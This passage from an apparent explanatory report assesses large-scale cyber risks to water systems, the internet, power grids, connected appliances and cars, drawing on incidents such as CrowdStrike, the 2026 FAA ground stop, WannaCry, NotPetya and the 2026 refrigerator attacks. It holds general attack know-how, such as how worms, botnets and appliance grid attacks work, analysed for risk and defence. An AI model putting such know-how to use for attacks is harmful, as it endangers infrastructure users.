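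Poisoning people on a doomsday scale would require many of these failures at once, in many separate water systems with different pumps, tanks and chemicals. A successful attack on one small plant could still make people seriously ill. Cutting off the water supply is easier than poisoning it, as the attacks on American utilities in 2026 showed. Even if nobody hacked a water plant, a long blackout could stop its supply once its backup generators ran out of fuel.

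## Could the internet and the cloud be brought down?

The internet has no central machine that an attacker could switch off, but many organisations depend on the same few security programs, cloud providers and private networks. When one of these fails, airports and hospitals far apart can stop working at the same time. Two of the widest recent failures, in July 2024 and November 2026, were accidents that lasted hours or days.

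### Why there is no off switch

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks run by phone companies, universities, governments and businesses. Each network sends the networks it connects to a list of the addresses it can reach, and they pass the information on. When a cable breaks, the routers (devices that direct traffic) on either side drop that route and use another, which may be slower. A small island with only one cable may lose its connection altogether.

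The internet's directory is just as spread out. To open a website, a browser has to ask a name server to turn the site's name into a numerical address. The top level of the directory has only 13 root server addresses, but 12 separate organisations run them, and each address leads to many machines, with well over a thousand in total around the world. Lower-level name servers also store recent answers, so most people would not immediately notice if all the root servers went down.

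Governments have shut down the internet within their own borders. Egypt's did so for about five days in 2011 by ordering the country's few large providers to disconnect. An intruder trying to shut down the whole internet couldn't give such orders and would have to break into providers one by one, in nearly every country, while engineers worked to reconnect them. An intruder who succeeded would also be cut off, as would an AI agent that worked through the internet.

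Alternative routes don't help when the service at the other end fails. Thousands of businesses may rent computers from one cloud provider or check passwords through one login service. According to Cybernews' *US transport chief reveals reason for national ground stop* (2026), a Microsoft outage on 12 November 2026 affected organisations worldwide.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. Security software needs deep access to a computer to catch intruders, so the error crashed the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Because CrowdStrike's customers include many large organisations, the crashes still grounded flights, postponed hospital appointments and interrupted banking.

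CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download the fix. Technicians had to repair them by hand, often one at a time. Six days after the update, CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online.

The CrowdStrike outage was a common-mode failure. Computers at unconnected organisations crashed because they had all received the same faulty update, and none of them infected another. CrowdStrike promised to send future updates to a small group of machines first, which limits the damage because the release stops if those machines crash.

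The update left most data intact, so computers could be used again once repaired. An attacker who gained control of such an update channel could instead send software that erased data, and recovery would then depend on backups. The attacker would first have to break into a company that specializes in detecting intruders. The attack would reach only that company's customers, most of whom would still have a working internet connection.

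### The American ground stop of 13 November 2026

On the afternoon of 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, halted departures nationwide for about four hours. It was the longest such stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. L3Harris, the contractor that operates the FAA's communications network, had been installing a router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Messages flooded the network, and radio and radar links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports.

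MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* puts the flood at 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That is only 200 to 250 a second, a small load for modern equipment, but it destabilised the FAA's older devices. L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and a second site in Amarillo, Texas. The FAA also switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution.

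Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that some radar feeds and radio frequencies kept working, and controllers and pilots used them to land those flights safely. Halting departures kept more aircraft out of airspace that controllers could not monitor reliably. The harm was mostly disruption; AVweb's *Duffy to Testify Before Senate on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports more than 18,000 cancelled flights.

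People suspected a cyberattack or an AI almost at once. Three days before the failure, the FAA had extended an AI tool called SMART to all 22 centres. Thompson reports in *DHS Chief Says FAA Outage Shows No Sign of Attack* that the homeland security secretary said on the day of the failure that officials were looking into a possible link. SMART suggests route and schedule changes to avoid storms and congestion, and the FAA says its specialists review every suggestion.

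The next day, FAA head Bryan Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said officials did not believe it was a cyberattack. The Tribune's *"Don't believe so": US Transportation Secy rules out cyberattack in FAA outage* reports both statements. Both men spoke before investigators knew the exact cause, but none of the later explanations involves an attacker or an AI.

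A similar suspicion had proved wrong in January 2023, when a fault in the system that warns pilots of hazards grounded flights nationwide for about 90 minutes. Schaper (2023) reports in *Grounded flights were the result of employees deleting critical files, FAA says* that contract workers had accidentally deleted files while trying to fix a database.

The cause of the 2026 failure is still disputed. In *What caused the FAA ground stop?*, Boggs (2026) reported that Duffy first blamed a faulty router. Later explanations conflict with that account and with one another.

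| Date in 2026 | Source of the explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November | Duffy | A router was faulty |
| Late November | Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the equipment's maker | The device was not a router, and it worked as L3Harris had configured it, with an unnecessary function switched on |
| 30 November | L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made the problem worse |
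| 1 December | Bedford | A fault in the fibre line interfered with the installation, the technician forced it through, and messages flooded a backup copper line |
| 2 December | Duffy | The router was sound, but L3Harris had configured and placed it so that messages circulated repeatedly |

AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* includes the maker's reply, and Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) gives Bedford's testimony in more detail. The L3Harris technician had already tried and failed to install the device on 21 October.

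Each company directs blame away from itself, and Duffy blames the contractor, although he admitted that the FAA should have supervised it better. On 2 December he asked his department's inspector general to investigate. According to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, he also said L3Harris had not handed over its network logs. The company replied that FAA officials had been reading them since 14 November. The FAA, Duffy and L3Harris agree that the work in El Dorado led to a flood of messages on a network the control centres shared.

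AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell asked at the Senate hearing why this installation had disrupted the network when 68 earlier ones had caused no trouble. If one installation in 50 went wrong at random, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of 68 successes in a row (0.98^68 ≈ 0.25), so the earlier successes don't rule out a failure rate that high. A fault that requires an unusual combination of devices and lines can stay hidden even longer.

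Backups can also fail along with the equipment they are supposed to replace. In Bedford's account, the flood began on the backup line. In September 2025, breaks in two fibre cables cut both the main and secondary data paths serving two Dallas airports, grounding flights for about five hours. The FAA blamed L3Harris for not making sure the backups worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop at Dallas*.

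Rahmanan (2026) argues in the opinion article *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up* that an enemy might ground American aviation by overwhelming one shared network, without having to break into many control centres. She accepts that the technician had authorised access and that an outsider might never manage to reproduce the conditions. The accident is therefore good evidence that a local fault can spread across the country, but much weaker evidence that a hacker could cause such a fault. Even a successful hacker would be more likely to strand passengers than crash aircraft, as long as some radio and radar still worked.

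### What works without the internet, and how engineers restore it

If the internet failed, people would first lose services that run in distant data centres, such as webmail, online banking, shared documents and taxi apps. Most card payments need approval from a bank's computers, so many shops could take only cash. Telephone calls often travel over the same equipment as internet traffic. When the Canadian provider Rogers lost its network for about a day in July 2022, more than 12 million customers lost service, debit payments failed across the country, and some people could not reach emergency services.

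Equipment that keeps its instructions on site can work through an internet outage. A pump's controller still responds to the water level in its tank, and the grid's protective relays still work. Broadcast radio and satellite navigation signals don't need the internet. Hospitals can switch to paper records, although staff work more slowly and can't easily look up a patient's history. Supermarkets can sell what they have, but many would struggle to order more. An outage of a few hours is mostly an inconvenience, while one lasting weeks would threaten supplies of food and medicine.

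Networks are particularly hard to repair because engineers normally use the network itself to find the fault, send commands and talk to one another. In October 2021, a mistaken maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another. The company's name servers then disconnected themselves from the internet, and many of the tools engineers would have used to fix the problem stopped working. Facebook had to send people into the data centres, where security measures slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours.

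To avoid this problem, operators can install a separate management connection to important equipment, perhaps over another company's mobile network. They can give key staff phones from a second provider, or satellite phones, and keep passwords, contact lists and network diagrams on paper. These precautions fail if the separate connection unexpectedly shares a cable or login system with the main network, so operators have to test them with the main network switched off.

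Engineers usually start a repair by isolating the parts of the network they suspect. On 13 November, L3Harris blocked the two suspect sites before anyone knew exactly what was wrong with them. Engineers can then restart the central equipment and reconnect customers in groups, because millions of devices reconnecting at once could overload it again. After an attack, they also have to check that each machine is clean before reconnecting it, which can take much longer. But as long as the buildings have power, engineers can go to the equipment and work on it directly.

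### WannaCry and NotPetya

A worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, can do more lasting damage than a bad update. In 2017, two worms caused perhaps the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever, according to the GovAI report *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). Both used hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April.

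WannaCry, which appeared in May, encrypted files and demanded a ransom, apparently to raise money for North Korea. It infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours. Before encrypting a computer's files, it tried to contact a meaningless web address, and it left the files alone if the address responded. A security researcher registered the address for a small fee, which stopped most of the damage. Nobody knows for certain why the attackers included this kill switch. They may have released the worm by accident before it was ready.

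NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine, followed in June. It scrambled computers so thoroughly that paying a ransom could not restore them. Its makers had designed it to spread within an organisation's network, not between organisations over the internet, so about three quarters of its estimated 670,000 infections were in Ukraine. It still reached foreign companies with offices there, including the Danish shipping company Maersk, which it entered through a single computer in Ukraine running infected accounting software. It also harmed companies in Russia.

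In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch, or security update, for the main flaw, about two months before WannaCry and more than three months before NotPetya. It also said it knew of no WannaCry infections on Windows 10, its newest system at the time. Many computers were therefore already safe, but hospitals and companies with older or unpatched machines suffered badly.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya $10 billion. The NotPetya figure is based mainly on a study that added the reported losses of eight companies ($1.8 billion) to lost revenue among the firms that depended on them ($7.3 billion). Its total may be too low because it left out Ukrainian companies, or too high because some of the lost sales probably went to competitors or took place later. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about his country's losses,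 gives only $2.6 billion worldwide.

### How much worse it could have been

The GovAI report also estimates the damage from a worst-case version of either worm. WannaCry had been doubling about every 1.2 hours. If it had continued at that rate for another 12 hours, with no kill switch and no patched computers, it would have infected 248 million machines. At the same cost per machine, the damage would have been $2.2 trillion.

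Halstead and Righetti think that figure is far too high. A worm slows down as it runs out of uninfected computers, and people disconnect their networks when they hear about it. Costs also rise more slowly than infections, because a company may have to stop work when a tenth of its computers fail, so losing the rest adds less. In Lloyd's scenarios, a worm that infects tens of millions of computers costs $85 billion to $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the worst case in 2017 was plausibly around $100 billion. Defences have improved since then, so they use about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm released today.

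These figures cover only economic damage from worms that destroy or encrypt data. They leave out damage to machinery and harm to health, such as from WannaCry's disruption of English hospitals. A worm can wipe a million office computers in the same way, but wrecking a particular machine takes knowledge of the site, a requirement that also limits other industrial attacks. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli worm that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, belonged to an operation that reportedly cost $1 billion to $2 billion, including practice on mock centrifuges.

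Some worms before WannaCry did little except clog networks with traffic. They fit the dead internet scenario better, but Halstead and Righetti expect recovery from them to be quicker and easier because the data survives.

### The elite exploit bottleneck

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it works against software on more than 10 million machines, gives an attacker extensive remote control, and doesn't require the victim to make a mistake, such as opening an attachment. They argue that the main thing stopping less skilled attackers from launching major worms is a lack of such exploits.

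The history of worms supports this. Individual hackers released many of them before 2005, often by email, and some infected millions of computers. Then email filters improved and software companies began sending regular patches. The report's dataset of major worms contains only two released since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, and both appeared within a few months of the leak. North Korea apparently could not build such an exploit itself but quickly made a worm once it had one.

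Building a damaging worm is difficult even with an elite exploit. Halstead and Righetti think a skilled lone hacker has almost no chance of developing such an exploit within a year. They put the chance of building the worm at only 1 to 20% for a hacker who is given the exploit.

Their risk model sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable governments. For each class, it multiplies the probability that attackers can launch a worm by the probability that at least one of them would want to. This gives p₁ to p₅, which the model combines as follows:

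P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying the result by the damage of a typical attack gives the expected damage. For example, a 20% annual chance of a $10 billion attack means an expected $2 billion a year. The formula treats the classes as independent, but a new leak would help several of them at once, making several attacks together more likely than the formula suggests.

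GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute then surveyed cybersecurity experts and people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Twenty-one people took part in mid-2025 and 17 around the end of the year. They compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits after three months of full-time work. In the second world, anyone could download the AI, and it had no safeguards.

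The median estimated chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled in the second world. Expected annual damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The risk model, which counts only the first major attack, gave an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. Respondents disagreed about how willing governments would be to release worms and how capable criminal groups are. Only four cybersecurity experts answered the second survey, so the results are useful mainly for their order of magnitude.

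The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. When they answered, AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into exploits. Anthropic's Claude Mythos became much better at writing exploits in 2026, and Halstead and Righetti now call both dates conservative. They do not think AI has met their definition yet, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available when they wrote. But they find it hard to rule out that an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone could download, would meet it. Such models have recently trailed the leading ones by only months in hacking tests.

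AI can also find flaws for defenders and write patches, but owners still have to install the patches. Halstead and Righetti guess that 90% of users of common software install a patch within two weeks to three months, so they expect a more capable AI to raise the risk during that period. The longer-term effect is less clear, because companies can use the same AI to remove flaws before releasing their software.

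### Modest losses, and how much was luck

Sceptics point out that cyberattacks have cost much less than the warnings suggested. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, Halstead says that NotPetya, which may have been the costliest attack ever, did $10 billion of damage without changing the world, and that other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. The security technologist Bruce Schneier says he isn't worried, because defenders can fix the flaws that AI finds, though he calls the period before they catch up "kind of scary". The philosopher Carissa Véliz replies that past losses are a poor guide to a technology with no precedent.

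Schneier's remark that AI did not do very well when told to break into a network is out of date. The article appeared before Claude Mythos, and models have now taken over whole simulated networks. His point about who benefits in the long run doesn't depend on that remark.

Halstead's later work with Righetti gives the best argument against relying on the record. WannaCry had a kill switch that its makers had no need to include, and NotPetya's makers chose to limit its spread. Maersk nearly lost all its data, but a backup server in Ghana survived because a local power cut had taken it offline shortly before the worm struck. If a programmer had decided differently, or the power in Ghana had stayed on, the 2017 attacks would have cost considerably more.

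Defenders also had bad luck that year, since neither worm would have spread as it did if the American tools had not leaked. Some of the limits did not depend on luck, however. Engineers had written the patch and made Windows 10 harder to attack before either worm appeared, and governments have lasting reasons to limit a weapon that might spread to their own companies.

Allowing for luck therefore justifies planning for a worm perhaps 10 times as costly as NotPetya, but it doesn't make the dead internet scenario much more likely. A loss of $100 billion would have been about 0.12% of world economic output in 2017, and most of it would have come from businesses that couldn't use their computers for days or weeks while the internet itself kept running.

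## Connected devices in homes, shops and on the grid

A connected device can harm people in three ways. It can injure someone directly, for example by overheating or delivering the wrong dose of a drug. It can join a botnet, a large group of hijacked devices commanded together, and help overload a website or network. It can also switch on or off at the same moment as thousands of other devices and upset the balance of the power grid. Attackers have started fires through connected refrigerators and built botnets of perhaps millions of devices. The evidence that they could black out a grid through appliances or batteries comes from simulations.

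### What an ordinary appliance can do

Most household appliances can do little harm to people. A British wall socket supplies about 3 kilowatts (kW), enough to boil a kettle or start a fire. A robot vacuum cleaner weighs a few kilograms and moves slower than walking pace. Appliances that produce heat usually contain a thermal cut-out, such as a metal strip that bends as it warms and breaks the circuit, or a fuse that melts once and stays broken. Neither is controlled over a network, and the owner can also unplug the appliance.

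These limits have gaps. A cut-out responds to the temperature inside the appliance, so it may not stop a towel left on a heater from catching fire. Unplugging helps only if somebody is awake and at home. If the same software runs the appliance and enforces its temperature limit, an intruder could change both. A cut-out also can't prevent the harm from an appliance that stops working. A frail person who lives alone could die if the boiler stays off during a severe frost.

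A connected lock on a front door usually turns an ordinary bolt, which people inside can still turn by hand, so a hacker who controls the lock can more easily let a burglar in than trap a family in a fire. To let people out, offices and blocks of flats with electric locks depend on release buttons and on locks that open when the power fails, but a badly installed system may have neither.

Medical devices can be much more dangerous, because a modest change in dose can kill. In 2019, Medtronic recalled some older insulin pumps because a person nearby could have changed their settings by radio. The US Food and Drug Administration knew of no patient harmed this way. An attacker who has to stand near each victim can't injure thousands of people at once, but this limit weakens when a pump takes instructions through a phone or a server. Many hospital infusion pumps already get their dose limits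 from a central server, so one bad file could reach every ward, although nurses still set and check individual doses.

### The refrigerator attacks of autumn 2026

Supermarket freezers have heaters that melt ice off the cooling coils, normally for about two hours a day, according to Clubic's *Derrière les frigos piratés à 50 °C* (2026). On the night of 11–12 October 2026, attackers changed the defrost settings at about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets. Temperatures reached 50 °C for about six hours, as The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026) reports, and the shops had to throw away fresh and frozen food.

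Early accounts disagreed about whether there had been fires. Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026) reported that Paris prosecutors mentioned them on the first day. According to Eastern Eye's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food*, Intermarché's parent company said it had received no reports of fires, although some shops reportedly had smoke. Four weeks later, *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), by CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team, confirmed the fires and counted at least 15, while Clubic gives about 20.

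Fifteen fires at 700 sites is about 2%. The French term, *départs de feu*, covers both small fires put out at once and serious ones, and the report lists no injuries. Even so, the fires suggest that some units had no independent cut-out that stopped the heaters in time. The same fault could have killed someone in a building where people sleep.

Most of the damage was financial, and its size is uncertain. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* describes an Intermarché in Normandy where the manager found freezers at 40 °C and lost €3,000 of stock. His equipment was running again later that day, but he expected restocking to take nearly a week. If each of the chain's 300 affected shops had lost that much, the total would be €900,000. Intermarché reported losses of tens of millions, so either other shops lost far more or its figure includes damaged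 equipment and missed sales.

Shops connect their refrigerators so that contractors can monitor temperatures remotely and keep the records that food safety rules require. The equipment often stays in place for 10 to 15 years. Danfoss, the Danish maker of many of the affected controllers, said most of them were obsolete models that no longer received security updates. The attack was a common-mode failure, so a shop's choice of supplier partly determined whether it was affected. British retailers largely escaped because Danfoss is less popular in Britain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw*.

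France blamed a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for hacking supermarket refrigerators. CERT-FR cites traces of Farsi, the attackers' working methods and their use of the same computers to survey other French industrial equipment. This is a reasonable case, but Clubic points out that attackers can disguise an internet address and that a judicial investigation is not a conviction. Iran routinely denies such operations. The French report does not mention AI. Experts thought the attack had been easy, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*.

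A second wave on 1 and 2 November hit more than 100 establishments across Europe. In Estonia, an attacker set the refrigeration at one supermarket to 50 °C, but the shop's service company reacted quickly and prevented significant damage. KJZZ's *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack* (2026) reports that the Estonian authorities had already warned shop managers after the French attack.

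The attack with the greatest potential to harm patients reached the French blood service, EFS. EFS (2026) confirmed that an incident at a refrigeration contractor had affected cold rooms at three of its sites. The rooms held plasma and donor samples, with the samples kept at −30 °C. A French newspaper reported that the attackers had set the rooms to 110 °C. The rooms are very unlikely to have got that hot, because EFS lost no blood products. A technician on call noticed the problem, and staff moved the stock elsewhere. According to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Des chambres froides de l’Établissement français du sang victimes d’une cyberattaque*, EFS credited monitoring systems that did not depend on the contractor. Clubic reports that in the October attack, by contrast, the attackers had switched off the temperature alerts.

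The security company Forescout found 12,976 refrigeration services exposed to the internet in 99 countries (Ahmed, 2026, *12,976 Refrigeration Controls Found Exposed Online in 99 Countries*). Owners and contractors responded, and by 5 November the number of exposed controllers in the two affected product lines had fallen by 53%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026). But nearly half were still online at that point, more than three weeks after the first attack. In late November, Danfoss disclosed another critical flaw, for which it had no patch yet.

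If the attack had hit all 10,000 French supermarkets, it would have caused a serious food emergency. People would have lost most chilled and frozen food for perhaps a week, and refrigeration engineers would have had far more work than they could do in a day. Tins, pasta and flour would still have been on the shelves. To cause mass deaths, the attackers would also have had to stop deliveries for much longer, or destroy medicines that hospitals could not replace.

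### Botnets

A botnet requires much less of each device than the refrigerator attacks did. The device needs only a processor, an internet connection and a weakness that lets the attacker in, such as an unchanged factory password. At its peak in 2016, the Mirai botnet contained about 600,000 cameras, video recorders and home routers. That October, attackers used Mirai-infected devices to flood Dyn, an American company that ran name servers, with traffic. For parts of a day, many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites, although the sites were working.

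Botnets have since grown. In late 2025, the network company Cloudflare estimated that the Aisuru botnet had between one and four million devices. Cloudflare also reported a record flood of traffic that reached 31.4 terabits a second and lasted 35 seconds, and said its systems blocked it automatically. One of Mirai's largest attacks, on the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, had reached about 0.6 terabits a second. If two million devices took part in the record flood, each sent less than 16 megabits a second, which many home connections can manage.

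A flood of traffic works because every network connection has a fixed capacity. When thousands of people ring the same telephone number at once, ordinary callers can't get through, but nobody gains control of the telephone. Similarly, a flood fills the connection to a pump or a car company's server, but it contains no command that the machine would accept. The machine loses contact and either stops or continues under its local controller. People may still be harmed if they rely on the connection, for example to call an ambulance.

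An intruder can also use a hijacked camera to reach other equipment on the same network, and so do more than flood targets with traffic. But having a large botnet does little to help the intruder learn what the equipment in each building does.

### Switching appliances in step

Air conditioners, water heaters and car chargers draw enough electricity to affect the grid if many switch on or off at the same time. Suddenly adding 1,000 megawatts (MW) of demand has about the same initial effect on the grid's frequency as losing a 1,000 MW power station. To add that much demand, an attacker would need about 333,000 water heaters of 3 kW each, all switched off beforehand and able to start within seconds. In 2019, Britain's grid operator was holding enough reserve for a loss of that size.

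In *BlackIoT* (2018), Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor of Princeton University described how an attacker could disrupt a power grid by switching on many hacked appliances at once. In their simulation of the Polish grid at a summer peak, a 1% rise in demand overloaded power lines and set off a cascade of line failures that cut off 86% of the load. They calculated that about 210,000 air conditioners could produce that rise.

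The following year, Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick published a rebuttal, *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*. They used a much larger model, of a North American regional grid, and included the protective relays used on real grids. In their simulations, appliance attacks could trigger load shedding or split the grid into separate parts, but a complete blackout was very difficult to cause. Load shedding also removes part of the attack, because it cuts off any hijacked appliances in the districts it disconnects.

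Their result depends on how much the attacker knows. In 2022, Cardenas and two other colleagues found that an attacker who chose the time and place according to the state of the grid could do more damage than one who switched appliances without that information, which is hard to get from outside a control room. Load shedding also can't help if the appliances all switch off and leave the grid with too much power. The rebuttal therefore makes a national blackout through household appliances unlikely but doesn't rule out a regional one on a day when the grid is already weak.

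### The Texas battery claim

Grid batteries would suit such an attack better than water heaters because each is far larger and can switch from supplying power to absorbing it in a fraction of a second. Operators also use batteries as reserve, so an attacker who controlled them would reduce the grid's ability to correct the disturbance while adding to it.

Centrii, a security company founded in 2022, claims that attackers could destabilise the Texas grid by compromising about 1,500 battery units, or 5.4% of the state's fleet, potentially affecting 30 million people. Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as ‘billion-dollar-blackouts’ loom* (2026) reports that Centrii ran 10,000 simulations covering three levels of security. In the modelled attack, the batteries charge or discharge together, or respond late to the grid's signals, causing a cascading blackout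 in under two minutes. Centrii estimates the economic damage at $12 billion to $65 billion.

The claim is about attackers who already control the 1,500 units, so it isn't evidence of how hard that control would be to gain. Running a model 10,000 times shows how its results vary with its inputs, but not whether the inputs are right. Centrii's threshold for Britain is 29% of capacity, or about 400 units. These figures imply a fleet of nearly 28,000 units in Texas but only about 1,400 in Britain, so "unit" may not mean the same thing in both.

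A rough calculation suggests that the Texas attack would also need favourable conditions. Suppose the state's batteries can supply 20,000 MW and are all about the same size. Then 5.4% of them can supply 1,080 MW, and switching those from full discharge to full charge would shift the balance between supply and demand by 2,160 MW. That is less than the sudden loss of about 2,800 MW, the output of two very large generating units, that the Texas operator plans for. An attack could still cause a blackout if reserves were low, if the captured batteries were part of the reserve, or if the batteries switched back and forth repeatedly.

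Centrii also gives a 92% probability of a major attack on battery storage within five years. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 40% a year, which is very high given that no recorded cyberattack has caused a blackout close to this size. The company earns money by helping energy businesses assess such risks, and it calculates that Texas could secure its batteries for $800 million to $2.8 billion, far less than the predicted damage. According to Batteries International, the report is based on a peer-reviewed paper, so engineers can check the model. Until someone independent has done so, the claim is a good reason to test battery controls but not a reliable forecast.

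### A gadget or the maker's server

In February 2026, a man who wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a games controller found that he could also reach about 7,000 others in 24 countries. An AI coding assistant had helped him work out how his robot communicated with the maker's servers. The servers did not check properly which robots belonged to him, so he could see live pictures and floor plans from strangers' homes. He reported the flaw, and DJI said it had fixed it.

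He did not have to break into 7,000 homes. Someone who controls a manufacturer's server may be able to command an entire product line, and perhaps install new software that removes the old software's limits. That makes the server far more important than any single device. The possible harm depends on the product. Seven thousand vacuum cleaners can spy on people and bump into them. The same access to grid batteries, car chargers or medical pumps would be much more dangerous, so those servers deserve the strictest protection.

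An attacker does not always need a central server. The French refrigerators shared only a weakness, which the attackers could exploit repeatedly. A central server can also help defenders, because its owner can shut it down or send a repair to every device at once. Nobody could do that for obsolete controllers that no longer received updates. The server can also belong to a contractor that the device's owner has barely heard of, as the blood service discovered.

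Owners can limit the damage without knowing where an attack will come from. *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises American advice that operators should restrict the temperatures equipment will accept from its controller. Health-ISAC, which shares security warnings among healthcare organisations, recommends hard-wired cut-offs and separate temperature alarms. A hard-wired cut-off stops an overheating freezer whether the bad command came from a stranger, a faulty update or the maker's own server.

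## Cars: remote control, mass stopping and mass crashing

A car maker's server can connect to cars that weigh two tonnes and travel at motorway speed. Driverless taxis failed in large numbers in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, in March 2026, and both times cars stopped in the road and stayed there. There is no public record of anyone making a whole fleet crash. To do that, an attacker would have to change the software that steers and brakes the cars, which the usual remote functions don't affect.

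### What a remote party can do

A connected car has a mobile data link to its maker, but a person drives it. A driver-assistance car can also steer, brake and keep its distance from other traffic while a driver supervises. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel. The table shows what is typical of each type, though models differ.

| | Connected car | Driver-assistance car | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
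| What a remote party can normally do | Locate it, lock or unlock it, sound the horn, start the engine or prevent starting, send updates | The same, including updates to the assistance software | Choose its destination, take it out of service, send updates, advise the driving software |
| What stays inside the car | Steering and braking, which the driver controls | Steering, braking and automatic emergency braking | Steering, braking and collision avoidance |
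| Who can step in on the spot | The driver | The driver | Passengers can ask it to pull over; emergency crews can move it by hand |

At Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, staff advise a car remotely when its software is uncertain, but the car still drives itself. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), operators around the world differ in how far their staff monitor or control the cars. Where staff can steer a car directly, an intruder with access to their workstation could too, but would need a steady video link and a person or software to drive each car.

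### Between the server and the brakes

When an owner unlocks a car with a phone, the command passes through the maker's server to a modem in the car. The modem sends it to a gateway, a small computer that filters messages to the networks linking the engine, steering and brake controllers. A strict gateway allows the command to unlock the doors but blocks anything addressed to the brakes. The brake controller may also ignore unsafe commands, such as a parking command at speed. In most cars, the pedal can still push fluid to the brakes if the electronics fail, and a shaft joins the steering wheel to the front wheels. A few newer models have no steering shaft and rely on duplicate motors and computers instead.

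The best-known car hack got through several of these layers. In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek hacked into a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network while a journalist drove it on a motorway near St Louis. They changed the radio and air conditioning settings, then disabled the transmission so the engine no longer drove the wheels. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes at low speed. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse.

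Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and the mobile operator blocked the route the researchers had used. Owners had to install the repair from a USB stick or visit a dealer, because the cars could not download it. The Jeep hack is good evidence that a remote attacker can endanger the people in one car, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could do the same to thousands of cars, or to cars designed since by makers who knew about the hack.

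More recent flaws have mostly been in the websites that owners, dealers and employees use. In 2024, Sam Curry and other researchers found that they needed only a car's number plate to take over the remote functions of most Kias made since 2013. They could locate a car, lock or unlock it, sound its horn and start its engine. That November, Curry and Shubham Shah found a flaw in a Subaru staff website that gave similar control, along with a year of each car's location history. Both companies fixed the flaws, neither of which gave access to the steering or brakes.

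A stalker could do serious harm with those functions. An engine running in a closed garage could also poison people in the house, though cars typically shut off a remotely started engine after 10 or 20 minutes. These dangers to particular people do not amount to cars hunting pedestrians.

In 2010, a man who had lost his job at a dealership in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's login to remotely disable more than 100 customers' cars. The dealership had fitted the cars with devices that could prevent them from starting if a buyer missed payments, but could not stop a moving car. Some owners' cars would not start or their horns would not stop, and some owners missed work. The dealership ended the problem by changing its passwords.

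### Why updates matter most

As with household devices, hacking the maker's server is more dangerous than hacking any single car. An over-the-air update can replace the software that enforces the limits just described. A malicious update sent from the server would go to every car of a model, and the cars are designed to accept updates from that source.

Car makers therefore sign their updates. The maker runs the update through a function that produces a short fingerprint, then encodes the fingerprint with a secret key. The car decodes it with a matching public key and compares it with a fingerprint it computes from the update it received. If anyone has changed a single character of the update, the fingerprints differ and the car does not install it. A thief who copies the maker's files cannot produce an update that cars will install without the secret key, which the maker can keep in a device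 that never releases it.

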